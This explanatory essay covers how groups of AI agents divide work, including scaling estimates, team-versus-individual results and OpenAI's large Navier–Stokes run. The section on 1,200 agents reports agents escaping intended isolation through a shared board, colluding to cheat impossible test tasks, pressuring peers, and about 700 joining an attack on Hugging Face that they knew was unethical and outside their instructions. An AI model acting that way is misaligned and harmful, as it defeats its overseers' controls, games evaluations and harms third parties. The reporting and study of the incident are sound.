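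Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a problem needs ten successive breakthroughs, and an agent takes an hour on average to find each one, however long it has already been looking. One agent needs ten hours on average. If four agents work separately, the fastest finishes after about seven hours. If they share every breakthrough, whichever agent finds one first moves the whole group forward, and they finish in 2.5 hours.

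Sharing works this well only if the agents keep searching in different ways. If the four split into two pairs and both agents in each pair run the same search, the expected time doubles to five hours. If the problem needs only one breakthrough, sharing doesn't help, because four agents working separately would also find it in 15 minutes on average.

The agents also have to recognize a breakthrough. In a task of packing shapes into a rectangle, a program scored each method for them. One agent thought of placing pieces where they would touch as many others as possible, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from a message and made it faster, and a third improved the placement rule. The team scored 0.945, while the best of 60 agents working alone scored 0.883 in the same time.

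On Terminal-Bench, where agents often can't check partial solutions reliably, pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of tasks. When two agents worked separately, at least one solved 62.4%. This comparison slightly favoured the separate agents, because they could submit two answers and the pair only one. When five agents had to share one agent's computing budget on two of the puzzle games, they also did worse than a single agent using all of it.

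Park and colleagues didn't test a team with a manager, so their results don't show whether one would have helped. The scores and numbered slots did replace some of what a manager does. The scores determined which plan was best, and the slots kept agents from all starting with the same approach. The researchers, not the agents, wrote these rules and put them in every agent's instructions.

### How much extra agents add

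The newsletter Understanding AI reports an estimate by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord of how well groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents divide up work. Economists use a parameter λ for this. In the usual form of the model, *N* agents make progress *N*^λ times as fast as one. A value of 1 means that they don't get in each other's way at all, and Ord puts these groups between 0.5 and 0.7, roughly the same as human teams:

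| Agents | Speed if λ is 0.5 | Speed if λ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

So AI agents still lose productivity when they work together. Ten groups of ten agents, each group working on a separate problem, would together make 32 to 50 times the progress of one agent, while all 100 working on one problem would make only 10 to 25 times as much. This favours many small groups when there are enough separate problems, but it doesn't show whether each group should have a boss.

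In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. In Dochkina's tests on simple tasks, quality stayed the same as groups grew from 64 to 256 agents. About 45% of the agents in the largest groups recognized that they weren't needed and sat out, without a manager dismissing them.

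When a program can score every attempt, several small teams may do better than one large team on the same problem. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. The ten teams beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, and a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared.

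Their explanation is statistical. Suppose a single agent scores 40 on average, a team of ten scores 60, and a team of 100 scores 70. Suppose also that scores in each case follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 separate agents would then score about 65 on average, and the best of ten small teams about 75. The large team does better than a typical small team, but it gets only one attempt while the small teams get ten.

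In this case, better coordination might remove the benefit of the teams' independence. If all ten teams followed one commander's plan, they would probably make similar mistakes, so keeping the best result would help less.

### How 1,200 agents organized themselves

In July 2026, a much larger group formed without anyone assigning it a commander. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, and they began working together to cheat the test. About 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the group organized itself. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates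 AI systems, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

At first, the agents mostly asked each other questions and exchanged information. Some agents with the same task formed teams. Within a few days, dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks were working on larger projects that could help them all. They built shared tools and used words such as "hold", "veto" and "owner" to avoid interfering with each other's work. Some of their efforts still broke down into conflict.

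Leaders did arise. An agent that joined about ten hours after the board began soon appointed itself coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Many of these agents passed work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work directly or indirectly from the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the share in the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

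This looks like the start of a chain of command, but the coordinator never controlled the whole group. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. A different agent became an important coordinator of the attack after making a breakthrough that the others could build on. The leading agents seem to have gained influence by offering useful plans or results, which any agent could try to do.

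Some assignments required a sacrifice. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little chance of completing their own tasks and persuaded them to run experiments that might end that chance. A purely selfish agent would refuse unless it had nothing to lose, but one that cared even slightly about the others might accept. For example, if an agent had a 2% chance of success and its experiment had a 10% chance of helping 300 others succeed, volunteering would be its best choice if it valued another agent's success at more than 1/1,500 of its own.

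The recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure, which suggests that some agents hesitated. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined, and some of the rest may have joined later. The agents realized that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. They took part because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

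Even agents with no taste for rank would have a reason to coordinate, because it avoids duplicated work. The agents Wijk and colleagues describe could talk to each other, unlike those in Mori and Johnson's game, so they could notice when too many were doing the same thing. Some of them turned to a self-appointed coordinator, which counts somewhat against Wentworth's guess that capable agents would make little use of hierarchy. It is less clear that they accepted the coordinator's right to command. Wijk and colleagues say the agents may have taken each other's assignments as instructions, but some may have treated them as good suggestions.

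Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified. The decline would probably have happened even if the coordinators had kept running, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack hadn't produced what the agents were looking for, though the group might still have depended on its leaders.

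The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than any account of why particular agents followed a leader.

### Copies trained to cooperate

About 95% of the agents in the July incident ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had separate tasks and could have competed, but they were far more alike than ten people in a warehouse. If they had similar aims and reasoned in similar ways, an agent could expect another's plan to suit its own aims fairly well, so it had less reason to check the plan before following it.

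According to Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company also now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. Brown called this very difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Imas and colleagues, whose model links firm size to coordination ability, add that OpenAI researchers have seen agents in such training easily revert to working separately.

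Agents without this training may make little use of each other even when they are free to. In *Tool-RoCo* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), language models controlled simulated robots that had to sort, pack or move objects together. In the most self-organized of four set-ups, only one randomly chosen robot was active at first, and it could bring in or release others. Across the tests, only about 7% of the models' actions brought in or released another agent. About 96% of those brought one in, so releases made up roughly one action in 400.

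Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models preferred to try things alone. The 7% figure doesn't prove this, since a robot that needed two helpers and called each once would reach 7% over 28 actions. The near absence of releases is more informative. The agents formed groups but rarely dissolved them, perhaps because they didn't consider that a helper could be in the way.

OpenAI later used large groups deliberately. In September 2026, it announced a proof that resolved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, after about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the company used remarkably little structure to coordinate them. OpenAI divided the agents into groups with different problems, shifted them to Navier–Stokes as they made progress, and used its Codex software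 to pass the best ideas between groups. Within each group, the agents organized themselves.

The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages, or roughly three per agent per hour. Dividing agents into groups and passing on only the best ideas reduces communication, as Arrow argued, but it didn't require anyone to direct each agent's work.

Still, OpenAI was in charge of the agents. It chose their goals and could redirect all of them at once, so it had more authority over them than most chief executives have over their staff. It is also unclear how much working together helped. Brown said it deserved less than 10% of the credit and the model itself deserved most of it, and that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

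Mollick argues that much of management exists because people have their own goals, forget to share information and protect their positions. He says AI agents have fewer of these problems, so they need less managing. Like Dai's argument about copies, Mollick's applies only to agents that share a goal.

None of these experiments gave agents with conflicting interests a manager and then let them decide whether to keep it. The July agents came closest to choosing their own leaders, but they may have followed them as much because of training as because they judged that following served their goals. Understanding AI asks what agents trained to cooperate will do when they meet agents that aren't their peers, and whether someone could trick them into working against their own users. An instrumentally rational agent would ask what it stood to gain before accepting a stranger's assignment, but an agent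 that had simply learned to help other agents might accept without asking.
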